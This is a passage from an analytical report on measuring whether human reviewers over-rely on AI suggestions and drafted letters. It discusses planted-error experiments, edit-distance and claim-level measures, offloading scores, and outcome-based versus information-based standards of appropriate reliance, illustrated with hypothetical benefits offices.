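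These experiments mostly report how often people ended up wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also measured how well people could tell planted errors from sound output. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then saw a language model's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had shifted some of the model's scores by at least two points to make them too generous or too harsh. Participants knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered its output.

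The agreement ratings separated 26 planted errors from 80 sound scores with an AUC of 0.77, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.0. That AUC is closer to Office C's 0.71 than to Office A's 0.93. Dong and colleagues conclude that the experts used the model critically instead of accepting all its output. The experts did distinguish errors from sound scores, but only modestly well, even though they had just watched each video and scored it themselves. A reviewer can also doubt a score and still follow it, so the researchers separately count how often revised scores moved towards the planted one.

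*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to help physicians find errors in a language model's recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

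In signal detection terms, a benchmark figure by itself can only make physicians more or less willing to follow the model in general, because it is the same for every case. A rating that changes from case to case can help them tell bad recommendations from good ones. The trial gave both cues together, so it can't show which one mattered, though the case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause. Some physicians may also have followed the traffic light instead of examining the case. They would then have done well in the trial but badly whenever the other models shared the error.

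There is less evidence on drafted text. The audit of discharge notes found one draft that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false passage, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a rate. A missing fact may be harder to catch than a false one, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page, as the review *For the record* points out. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a check of 800 consecutive reports found 117 with errors, and omissions were the most common type. An experiment that plants only false statements will probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

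Planted errors are also far more frequent than natural ones. They made up half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the 2025 trial and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment, compared with 10% in the benefits offices. The radiology researchers set their planted rate above the 14.6% they found in practice because they wanted a demanding test from a small sample. Frequent errors may make people suspicious and lower their threshold for rejecting a suggestion, so the share of errors caught in an experiment is a poor guide to the share caught in an office. Planting errors in a live caseload raises other problems. Sensitivity should transfer somewhat better than the share caught, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the system's own.

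That condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable system makes fewer errors but that the remaining ones look more convincing. If an agency reused its old test errors with a new system, its staff might catch nearly all of them but miss most of the errors the new system actually makes.

### What counts as wrong

Researchers who plant errors know which suggestions are wrong, but some planted errors may still not be fair tests. Dong and colleagues planted 34 errors and later dropped eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Dropping them was reasonable, but the remaining 26 were clearer, which probably raised the experts' apparent ability.

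Much casework is open to dispute. There is usually a correct answer to whether a claimant's income exceeds a limit, but there may not be one to whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple, and two competent officers could decide it differently. To make the measure more reliable, an agency could count a suggestion as wrong only if several officers, deciding separately, all reject it. But the measure would then cover only the most obvious errors, and reviewers' judgment may matter most in the cases it leaves out.

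When most of a system's suggestions are correct, even a few labelling errors can greatly inflate the measured rate of agreement when wrong. Suppose an auditor checks all 1,000 of Office A's cases and mislabels 5% of them at random. She recognises 95 of the 100 wrong suggestions but also marks 45 of the 900 correct ones as wrong, so almost a third of the 140 suggestions she labels wrong are actually correct. Reviewers accepted about 49 of the 95 real errors and 44 of the 45 false ones. Her labelling errors therefore raise measured agreement when wrong from 52% to 67%.

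Her mistakes may also not be random. If she sees the suggestion while deciding what the right answer was, it can sway her as it swayed the reviewer, and the audit will miss wrong suggestions that persuade them both. In the teaching-video study, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the model's commentary. The model's scores differed from those reference scores by 0.55 points on average, but from the experts' blind consensus by 0.85, about the same as a typical expert's. The researcher may have corrected some of the experts' mistakes, but Dong and colleagues recognise that the commentary could have swayed the researcher, and they treat the comparison with the blind consensus as the main one.

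Agencies often learn the right answer only through appeals, which don't reveal every error. Suppose the system wrongly suggested refusing 60 claims in Office A, and reviewers accepted 30 of those suggestions and overrode the other 30. Of the 30 claimants who were refused, 15 appealed and won. The 30 who received their benefit had no reason to appeal. Reviewers had accepted all 15 suggestions that the appeals exposed as wrong, so agreement when wrong, calculated from successful appeals, is 100%. The result would be the same however careful the reviewers were. Wrongly granted claims are also missing from the appeals data, because few people appeal against money they have received.

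A case may also change during an appeal. A claimant who wins after eight months may have produced a payslip that nobody had when the officer signed the refusal. The refusal was wrong, but more scrutiny would not have revealed the error, so counting it as overreliance would be unfair to the officer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging reliance by its outcomes where no correct answer exists, and they would count it as overreliance when someone relies on a model and doesn't achieve the desired result. For casework, this definition should be limited so that the officer answers only for what the file contained or what she could reasonably have asked for.

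Finally, accepted errors can range from minor to very harmful. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings in which clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. Both figures describe reliance on wrong suggestions, but the second is closer to what matters to patients.

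An office that sets monthly payments could weight each error by the money involved. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong, 90 by 20 euros and 10 by 600 euros, for a total of 7,800 euros. One officer accepts 50 of the small errors and 2 of the large ones, totaling 2,200 euros. Another accepts 42 small errors and all 10 large ones, totaling 6,840 euros. Agreement when wrong is 52% for both officers, but weighted by money it is 28% for the first and 88% for the second. Euros are an imperfect measure of harm, because losing 600 euros may mean eviction for one household and a smaller savings account for another.

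## Edit distance for drafted text

An officer who receives a drafted letter can keep its decision, correct its income figure and rewrite its opening. Recording this as one accepted or rejected suggestion would omit most of what she did. Researchers instead compare the draft with the final text, usually by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

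### Counting edits

The most common form is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Analysts can count in characters or in words. Suppose a draft reads "Payments start in May" and the officer changes it to "Your payments start in June". Ignoring capital letters, the distance is two words, because the shortest route is to insert "your" and replace "May" with "June". The distance is the same even if she deleted all four words and typed five new ones.

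A computer finds the shortest sequence of edits by filling in a grid. Each cell gives the edit distance between the draft up to that row's word and the final text up to that column's word.

| | (nothing) | your | payments | start | in | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| payments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| in | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
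| May | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first row counts only insertions, and the first column counts only deletions. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), or the cell above and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (a substitution) or unchanged if they match. For the bottom right cell, the options are 2 + 1, 2 + 1 and 1 + 1, so the distance is 2.

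Two edits are a large change to a sentence and a tiny one to a three-page letter, so researchers divide by length, but they don't all use the same length. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, divide by whichever text is longer, the draft or the final version. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) divides by the length of the draft. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a vendor's figure that divides by the length of the final note. The choice matters most when an officer shortens or expands a draft:

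| | Edits | ÷ draft | ÷ longer text | ÷ final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words cut to 80 | 120 | 60% | 60% | 150% |
| 80 words expanded to 200 | 120 | 150% | 60% | 60% |

The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) measures how much translators change machine output when they correct it, a job known as post-editing. It divides the number of word edits by the length of the corrected text, but counts moving a block of words as a single edit. If an officer changes "you must reply by Friday" to "by Friday you must reply", the Levenshtein distance is four edits (two deletions and two insertions), or 80% of the sentence's length. HTER counts one move, or 20%. HTER is therefore fairer when an officer moves the decision from the end of a letter to the beginning without rewording it.

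### Two edits to a decision letter

Suppose the benefits system drafts a 120-word letter telling a claimant that she is eligible for support. The letter gives her monthly income as 1,240 euros, but her payslips show 1,420, which is above the limit. One officer inserts "not" before "eligible", which reverses the decision with an edit rate of only 0.8% (1 ÷ 121). A second officer replaces 40 words to make the letter friendlier, for an edit rate of 33%, but leaves the wrong income and the wrong decision in place. Correcting both errors would take two edits, inserting "not" and changing the income figure, for a rate of 1.7%.

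A manager who took edit rates as a sign of scrutiny would rank the second officer far above the first. Office B, whose reviewers accept every suggested decision, could have the highest edit rate of the three offices if its staff edited for tone. Counting characters doesn't help, since changing "you are now eligible" to "you are not eligible" reverses the meaning but changes only one character. *MindCopilot* (2026) likewise criticizes Levenshtein distance for counting a trivial substitution as much as a corrected name or fact, and proposes weighting each edit by what it changes.

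An agency would learn more by sorting edits by type. Surface edits change wording, order or layout. Factual edits change what the letter says about the claimant's circumstances. Outcome edits change the decision, the amount or the date it takes effect. The 40 edits in the friendlier letter are all surface edits.

Some edits are hard to classify. "You are eligible" and "you may be eligible" differ by two words, but only the first is a decision the claimant can rely on. Clinicians often make changes like this. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) studied notes drafted by ambient scribes, systems that listen to a consultation and write it up. When clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it.

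In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) sort edits in more detail, using 30,000 notes from a commercial scribe. They first divide the differences between draft and final note into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that serves a single intention. Then they ask whether each edit changes clinical content, whether the material given to the model supports it, and whether it reflects one clinician's taste. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or correction that the model's inputs didn't support.

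Jeong and colleagues want to filter out these unsupported edits because a model trained on them may learn to invent facts. For an agency worried about rubber-stamping, the same edits are some of the best evidence that officers are not simply approving drafts. An officer who adds that the claimant's daughter moved out last week, a fact the system had no access to, has drawn on something other than the draft.

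Sorting edits automatically is still unreliable. Jeong and colleagues compared a language model's labels with those of nurse practitioners on simulated edits to hospital summaries. The model and the nurses agreed on whether an edit changed clinical content in 18 of 24 cases, and on whether it reflected personal preference in 13 of 25, about the rate a coin toss would give. The nurses were unanimous about personal preference in only 16 of those 25 cases.

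### Comparing meaning instead of words

Another approach is to measure how far the meaning moved. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. If the lists for the draft and the final text are *A* and *B*, then

cosine similarity = (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| × |*B*|)

where *A* · *B* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*A*| is the square root of the sum of *A*'s squared entries. For the two short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Identical texts score 1.

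Small and colleagues call one minus this similarity "semantic change". In their test, doctors edited 31.5% of the average AI-drafted summary, but the semantic change was only 2.4%. Most of the editing probably did leave the meaning unchanged. But the measure responds mainly to subject matter, and the 2.4% is not the share of statements altered. Small and colleagues explain that notes about pneumonia score as more similar to notes about influenza than to notes about knee replacement. A letter that grants housing support and one that refuses it have the same subject, so inserting "not" may barely change the score.

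*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers a scribe that doctors have used 2.3 million times. The paper scores structured fields differently. A field with a fixed list of options gets zero if the doctor picks a different option from the draft's, and the overall score is the unweighted average across fields. This would catch a reversed decision if the decision had its own field. But in a form with ten fields, changing only the decision from "grant" to "refuse" would give 90%, the same as changing only the preferred contact method. The paper also notes that the score measures agreement between the draft and the doctor, not accuracy.

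The third option is to compare the texts claim by claim. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) does this for replies to patients. It splits a clinician's own reply into sentences and uses a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Content that appears only in the clinician's reply is an expected addition, and content that appears only in the draft is an expected deletion. The score is

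edit-F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose the benefits letter makes ten claims. Reversing the decision deletes one and adds one, leaving nine matches, so the score is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. The friendlier letter makes the same ten claims as the draft and scores 1. Unlike edit distance, this score ranks the two officers correctly. But correcting the office's telephone number would also score 0.90, so somebody has to decide which claims matter. The wrong income figure also counts as a match, because it appears in both the draft and the final letter.

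### Drafts sent unchanged

The share of drafts sent unchanged is the simplest measure, and seems closest to a count of rubber-stamped drafts. Like the agreement rate, it proves that errors got through only if it exceeds the share of drafts that were free of errors. Below that level, officers may have left only sound drafts unchanged, or they may have reworded the sound drafts and signed faulty ones without changes.

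Taylor and colleagues measured both edits and quality concerns for an ambient scribe that 31 physicians tried at UC Davis Health in California in July and August 2024. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. They reported no quality concerns with 68% of a separate sample of 356 drafts. If the two samples are comparable, physicians must have edited many notes that contained no errors, and the unedited share is weak evidence of whether they missed any.

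If an agency started to question officers about unchanged drafts, an officer could also avoid being questioned by adding a comma to each draft. Short drafts go out unchanged more often than long ones even when people read both equally carefully, so a switch from full decision letters to brief acknowledgements would raise the share of unchanged drafts.

Measures of how much drafted text officers keep also need a baseline, because officers might have written some of the same words without the draft. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story, with or without an AI suggestion. They compared every answer with the same suggested text, even if the writer hadn't seen it. People who had seen a complete suggested answer wrote answers more similar to it. In a benefits office, the baseline could be high. If officers keep 80% of a drafted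 letter, but letters they write from scratch share 60% of their words with the draft because everyone uses the same standard paragraphs, the draft's influence on the wording is closer to 20 percentage points than 80.

### How much people edit at work

Most published figures on drafting tools in use come from medicine. At UC Davis, physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, but their individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited scribe drafts. Most (175) were moderate editors, who left 5.5% of note sections unchanged. Another 28 made several times as many changes, probably because they restructured whole drafts. An office average would hide the difference between these groups, and an officer's edit rate is more informative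 when compared with her own past rate than with a colleague's.

Many clinicians don't use drafted replies to patients at all, so they never edit them. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 messages sent at Stanford Health Care between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians had used the draft for 132 of them (8.4%). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial in a Dutch-speaking hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227, which is 43% of the replies started from a draft and 25% of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 and also reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom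 used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

Selective use of drafts distorts edit rates. If staff discard the worst drafts and write their own replies, an analyst who measures edits only in the drafts they used will find light editing and may conclude that nobody is checking. The same can happen within a document. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edited heavily or used the scribe only for the sections they considered reliable. Light edits to those sections would reflect the clinicians' earlier judgment that the tool was reliable there.

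A benefits officer may have less freedom to discard a draft than a doctor answering a message, and her letters probably contain more required wording, so neither the 9% nor the 8.4% is a sensible target for her.

### Edit size and the removal of errors

Edit distance indicates careful review only if people who edit more leave fewer errors behind. None of these field studies measures this relationship draft by draft, but several include relevant evidence.

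Small and colleagues used 100 hospital admissions from December 2023. For each, a trainee doctor spent ten minutes on the patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries. Physicians had written one during the patient's stay, and a language model had drafted the other. The trainees were not told which was which. They changed 44.8% of the physicians' summaries and 31.5% of the model's. Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the model's drafts were better.

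Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They rated the model's summaries more complete, which supports that reading. But they found fewer fabricated or mistaken statements in the physicians' version in 52 of 200 comparisons, and fewer in the model's version in only 19. Most of the differences were slight. The trainees may have edited the model's drafts less partly because they missed errors, and edit distance can't distinguish that from better drafting. The model was also early (a combination of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and the three-minute limit was tight.

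The UC Davis figures suggest that physicians can edit drafts more to suit their taste than to correct errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, yet the median note in their specialty had 34.4% of its words changed. Family doctors found faults, a few of them serious, in some of their drafts and changed a median of 8.3% of the words. The 34.4% figure comes from just 21 notes, and the vendor may have measured edits on different notes from the ones physicians rated. Taylor and colleagues plan to compare edit figures with error ratings.

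*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested the effect of editing more directly. Physicians reviewed notes from consultations that an AI system or a human clinician had conducted, and they thought they had a clinically significant reason to change 40% of the sections. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. The edits may still have fixed problems the panel didn't score, and many only shortened text that the AI system had made too long.

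Reviewers can remove errors in some conditions. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, which predates current drafting tools, counted errors at each stage of dictation.

| Errors remaining | 75 discharge summaries | 83 office notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 3,892 | 2,513 |
| After a transcriptionist's review | 195 | 128 |
| After the physician signed | 163 | 53 |

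The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. The physicians then removed 59% of the remaining errors in the office notes but only 16% in the discharge summaries. About 85% of the original errors concerned general English, such as a wrong or missing everyday word, and a reader can often spot these from the sentence alone. In the discharge summaries, transcriptionists removed 96% of the general errors and 89% of the errors in clinical information. A modern language model writes fluent sentences, so more of its errors are likely to be in clinical information. Counting errors before and after review takes far more work than computing an edit distance, but it measures how many of the errors reviewers remove, which edit distance does not.

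### Errors that leave no edit

If a draft doesn't mention that the claimant reported a disability, and the officer doesn't notice, the edit log contains no record of the omission. Comparing the draft and final text claim by claim doesn't reveal it either, because neither text mentions the disability.

Omissions were the most frequent fault in the UC Davis drafts, affecting 18% of those the physicians rated. At Stanford, the drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors than those they discarded (0.27 per draft against 0.69), so clinicians seem to have screened out many bad drafts. Wrong names and incomplete answers became rarer, but a few subtler faults became slightly more common, including failing to tell the patient when to seek urgent care.

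Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, reasoning that obvious faults put people off a draft but subtle ones don't. The evidence on subtle faults is thin. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two of the 132 drafts. The error codes also came from a language model, and they matched a physician's for only 50 of 100 messages in a test set.

To find an omission, an analyst needs the draft, the final version and a third text that shows what the draft should have contained. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* collected all three for a Melbourne hospital in June and July 2025: the consultation transcript, the uncorrected draft and the note the clinician filed. For a benefit claim, the application and its attachments could replace the transcript. An agency that stores only the draft and the final letter could not make the same comparison.

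### Estimating the work a tool replaced

Two officers can produce the same letter in very different ways. One asks a tool to write the whole text and signs it, while the other works out the decision, asks for help with one paragraph and checks the result. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to measure this difference by estimating how many steps of the work the tool saved.

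They start from a recording of the person's screen, clicks and keystrokes. Software based on language models turns the recording into a list of *n* steps and identifies those that involved the AI tool. A language model then replaces each of these with the steps an average person would have needed without the tool, which gives a longer, imagined list of *m* steps. Then:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

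Suppose an officer takes six steps to issue a letter, and one of them is asking the tool for a draft. If the model estimates that an average officer would have needed five steps to write the letter herself, the imagined list has 5 + 5 = 10 steps and the score is (10 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.40. If the model instead estimates that she would have filled in a standard template in two steps, the score for the same six steps is (7 − 6) ÷ 7, or 0.14.

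Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The share of the final code that came from the tool, which is closer to an edit measure, was also higher in the one-hour group (15.2% against 5.2%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072).

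This result depends heavily on how many imagined human steps the model substituted for each AI-assisted one. Developers given one hour took an average of 17 AI-assisted steps out of about 150, and those given four hours took 18 out of about 176. These averages imply that the model replaced each AI-assisted step with roughly eight human ones in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. The one-hour group may well have handed over bigger pieces of work, and Padmakumar and colleagues found that this group more often reused the tool's output directly. But if the model had substituted four steps instead of eight for the one-hour group, that group's score would have been about 0.26, below that of the four-hour group.

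Padmakumar and colleagues checked the imagined steps in several ways. People rated over 85% of a sample as at least moderately plausible, and scores stayed similar when a different language model generated the steps. The imagined workflows were also closer to real human workflows for the same task than to those for other tasks. These checks make it unlikely that the steps are nonsense, but they don't establish that the number of steps is right. A plausible account of writing a letter by hand could have three steps or twelve. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the "average user" is a further difficulty, because a tool saves an expert fewer steps than a beginner.

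They also asked the developers ten questions about their submitted code to see whether heavy reliance went with poor understanding. Across all participants, the correlation was weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.440 only after they excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had relied on the tool a good deal and still understood their code. Some of them had used it to learn how to build features they couldn't have built alone. Removing people who don't fit a trend always strengthens it, so the cut-off for overreliance that the study derives from the remaining participants needs testing on new ones.

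For an agency looking for rubber-stamping, a more serious problem is that the score compares the officer's work with the same work minus the tool, not with a proper review. Suppose the officer opened the payslips as one of her six steps but skips them next time. The imagined list copies her unaided steps, so the payslips disappear from both lists. Her score rises only from 0.40 (4 ÷ 10) to 0.44 (4 ÷ 9), although she has stopped checking the one document that would have shown the income figure to be wrong.

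## How much reliance would be right

Switch rates, accepted errors and edit logs record what reviewers did. To call their reliance excessive, an agency also needs a standard for how often, and in which cases, they should have followed the suggestion. Researchers disagree about that standard. Some take an outcome-based (or outcome-graded) view and consider only whether the suggestion proved right. Others take an information-based view, which includes strategy grading, and consider whether accepting was the best choice given what the reviewer could have known at the time.

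### A sound decision that turns out wrong

Suppose a claimant reports an income below the limit for support, but two payslips and a tax record in her file show an income above it. The reviewer plans to grant the claim, but the system suggests "refuse", so the reviewer checks the payslips again and refuses. Months later, the employer admits that it had recorded another worker's wages under the claimant's name. Suppose also that refusal is right for 95 of every 100 files that look like this one.

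If the reviewer refuses all 100, the outcome-based view counts 95 cases as appropriate reliance and five as overreliance, even though she did the same thing for the same reasons every time. Under the information-based view, all 100 are appropriate. If she had granted all 100, five of her decisions would count as good under the outcome-based view and none under the information-based view.

Experiments usually use the outcome-based standard, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls meeting it the "optimal target" of reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. They argue that seeing the best doctor in the world isn't a mistake just because the treatment fails. They also describe two identical loan applications for which a system makes the same prediction.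 One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by the outcome-based standard, relying on the system was appropriate for only one of them, even though no lender could have told them apart.

Outcome-based reliance can also be nearly perfect while the decisions are poor. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 classes with a system that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the system is right, so they follow it then and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the system they reach 82% and 55%. Both rely on it almost flawlessly by the outcome-based definition, though Blake is still wrong 45% of the time. This can't happen with only two answers, because anyone who knows that "refuse" is wrong also knows that "grant" is right, but it could easily happen when the decision is how many hours of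 home care someone should get.

The information-based view is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding what the reviewer should have expected. If she knows only past accuracy, the reviewers in the three benefits offices (82% accurate alone) should always follow the system (90%), and Office B cannot be faulted. If she can also use the details of the case, the answer may change. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. She might also learn that the system almost never wrongly suggests "grant", accept all of those suggestions, and study only the refusals.

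The standard also has to depend on what the file contained, not on what the reviewer read. Otherwise a reviewer who never opens a file could never over-rely, since she would know of no evidence against the suggestion. With that condition, the information-based view seems the fairer way to judge the reviewer who refused the claim. Her agency should still record the refusal as an error and correct it, but the employer's records are what need to be fixed.

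### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the information-based view into a calculation. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research, which Office C illustrates. Its reviewers get 876 cases right, more than they would alone (820) but fewer than the system would alone (900). That suggests they under-rely on the system and should follow it more. But they accept 81 wrong suggestions and reject only 43 correct ones, which suggests they over-rely.

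The framework resolves this by separating how often reviewers follow the suggestion from how well they choose the cases. It treats each decision as a choice between the reviewer's initial judgment and the suggestion, and it uses five quantities:

- The reliance level is another name for the switch rate.
- The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the initial judgment or always following the suggestion.
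- The rational benchmark is the result of an ideal reviewer who makes the best possible use of the file, the suggestion and the initial judgment in each case.
- Reliance loss is what even the ideal reviewer would lose if she had to follow suggestions as often as the real reviewers do.
- Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following suggestions in the wrong cases.

Both losses are shares of the possible gain, which is the benchmark minus the baseline:

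reliance loss = (benchmark − best result at the actual reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best result at the actual reliance level − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the three offices, always following the system gives a baseline of 90%. We assume for now that the file lets an ideal reviewer tell every case apart. She would settle all 200 disagreements correctly, which together with the 760 shared successes gives a benchmark of 96%. The possible gain over the baseline is 60 cases. She would follow the suggestion in 140 of the 200 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 70%.

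Office A follows the suggestion in 138 cases. An ideal reviewer limited to following 138 suggestions would choose them all from the 140 cases in which the suggestion is right. She would get the other two wrong and finish with 958 right decisions.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| Best result at that level | 958 | 900 | 958 |
| Actual result | 934 | 900 | 876 |
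| Reliance loss | 2 ÷ 60 = 3% | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | 2 ÷ 60 = 3% |
| Discrimination loss | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% | 0 ÷ 60 = 0% | 82 ÷ 60 = 137% |

Office C's reviewers follow the system about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Their losses add up to 140% because they do worse than the baseline. Office B has the opposite fault. Its reviewers follow the system at the wrong rate, but none of their loss comes from choosing the wrong cases because they treat every case the same way.

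The split also depends on whether it is calculated for each reviewer or for the whole office. Suppose Office C had 20 officers with equal workloads, of whom 14 always followed the suggestion and six never did. On average, they would follow it in 140 of the 200 disagreements, 98 times rightly, and the six would rightly keep their own decision in 18 of the other 60. The office would again get 876 cases right. All of its loss would count as discrimination loss if calculated for the whole office, but as reliance loss if calculated for each officer, because an officer who always or never follows the suggestion does not choose between cases. Guo and colleagues calculate the split for each participant, and an agency should do the same.

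Both losses are measured in correct decisions, or another payoff the analyst chooses, rather than as the difference between two percentages. If the reviewer and the system were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, any level of reliance would give the same expected result, so a reviewer who followed the system 90% of the time would lose nothing. A count of accepted errors also gives the same weight to a near toss-up as to a case in which the evidence in the file clearly supported one answer.

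The benchmark is a maximum only for someone who must choose between the initial judgment and the suggestion, so Guo and colleagues overstate it when they call it the most that any decision-maker could achieve. If Office A's reviewers rechecked the files and also corrected 30 of the 40 shared errors, they would get 964 cases right, above the benchmark of 960. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes the broader complaint that research on clinical decision support mostly assumes a user who accepts or rejects an answer to the very question she has to decide.

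### How much the file reveals

The benchmark of 96% assumes that every file contains enough information to tell which side is right. If the files contain no such information, the suggestion has a 70% chance of being right in any disagreement, and the most accurate policy is to follow it every time. The appropriate reliance level then rises from 70% to 100%, and the benchmark falls to 90%, the same as the baseline. Both losses are undefined because calculating them requires dividing by the possible gain, which is now zero. Office B, which lost 100% of the possible gain under the first assumption, is as accurate as any office could be under this one.

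Office A's results show that its files contain clues. If they didn't, its reviewers would have settled about 115 of the 200 disagreements correctly, but they settled 174, far too many to be luck. If the offices receive similar claims, the benchmark for all three is therefore between 934 and 960. With a benchmark of 934, Office A loses nothing, Office B still loses 100%, and Office C loses 58 ÷ 34, or 171%.

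An agency without an Office A can estimate the benchmark by grouping similar cases. Suppose 80 of the 200 disagreements concern self-employed claimants, and the suggestion is right in 36 of those and in 104 of the other 120. A reviewer who knew only this would keep her own judgment for the self-employed and follow the system otherwise. She would settle 44 + 104 = 148 disagreements correctly, so the benchmark is at least 908. Finer groups will usually raise the estimate. But if every claim becomes its own group, the "ideal reviewer" knows how each one turned out, so the estimate rises to 960 and the information-based standard is the same as the outcome-based one.

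Guo and colleagues recognise the problem and calculate two estimates, a high one that treats the recorded outcomes as known and a low one based on grouped cases. They check the result on cases left out when forming the groups, to keep the groups from becoming too fine. Both estimates require somebody to establish the right answers first. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) suggests doing this through validation or expert consensus. Grouping requires those answers for many similar cases, which a small office may not have.

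The best policy also depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong grant, and the reviewer can't tell from the files which suggestions are wrong. If the system suggests "refuse" and she would grant, following the suggestion has an expected harm of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and granting has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should grant, even though the suggestion is probably right. She should follow a suggestion to refuse only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If the system suggests refusing in half of the 200 disagreements and granting in the other half, she should follow only the suggestions to grant, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%. The office would get 860 cases right, compared with 900 if she followed every suggestion, but the harm from disputed cases would fall from 120 units to 100.

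### What sign-off is for when reviewers can't improve accuracy

If always following the suggestions is the most accurate policy, the agency could issue them directly and save its reviewers' time. There are still reasons to keep a person involved, but not all of them justify having someone sign every case.

Disagreements are useful even when the reviewer can't settle them from the file. In the three offices, the suggestion is wrong in 5% of the cases where the reviewer initially agrees with it and in 30% of the cases where she doesn't. Suppose a phone call to the claimant reveals the right answer half of the time. Calling the claimants in all 200 disputed cases would correct 30 wrong suggestions and bring the total of correct decisions to 930. Calling 200 claimants at random would correct about ten. The call also lets the reviewer hear from the person whose income is at stake, and may bring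 out facts that neither she nor the system had. But this works only if the reviewer forms her own view first and has time to call.

Accountability is a different reason. Schoeffer and colleagues describe human experts as keeping the power to override and ultimately bearing responsibility for the decision. That matters to a claimant because she has so little power herself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that institutional decision-makers can act on a recommendation, while the people they decide about can only respond, appeal or contest it.

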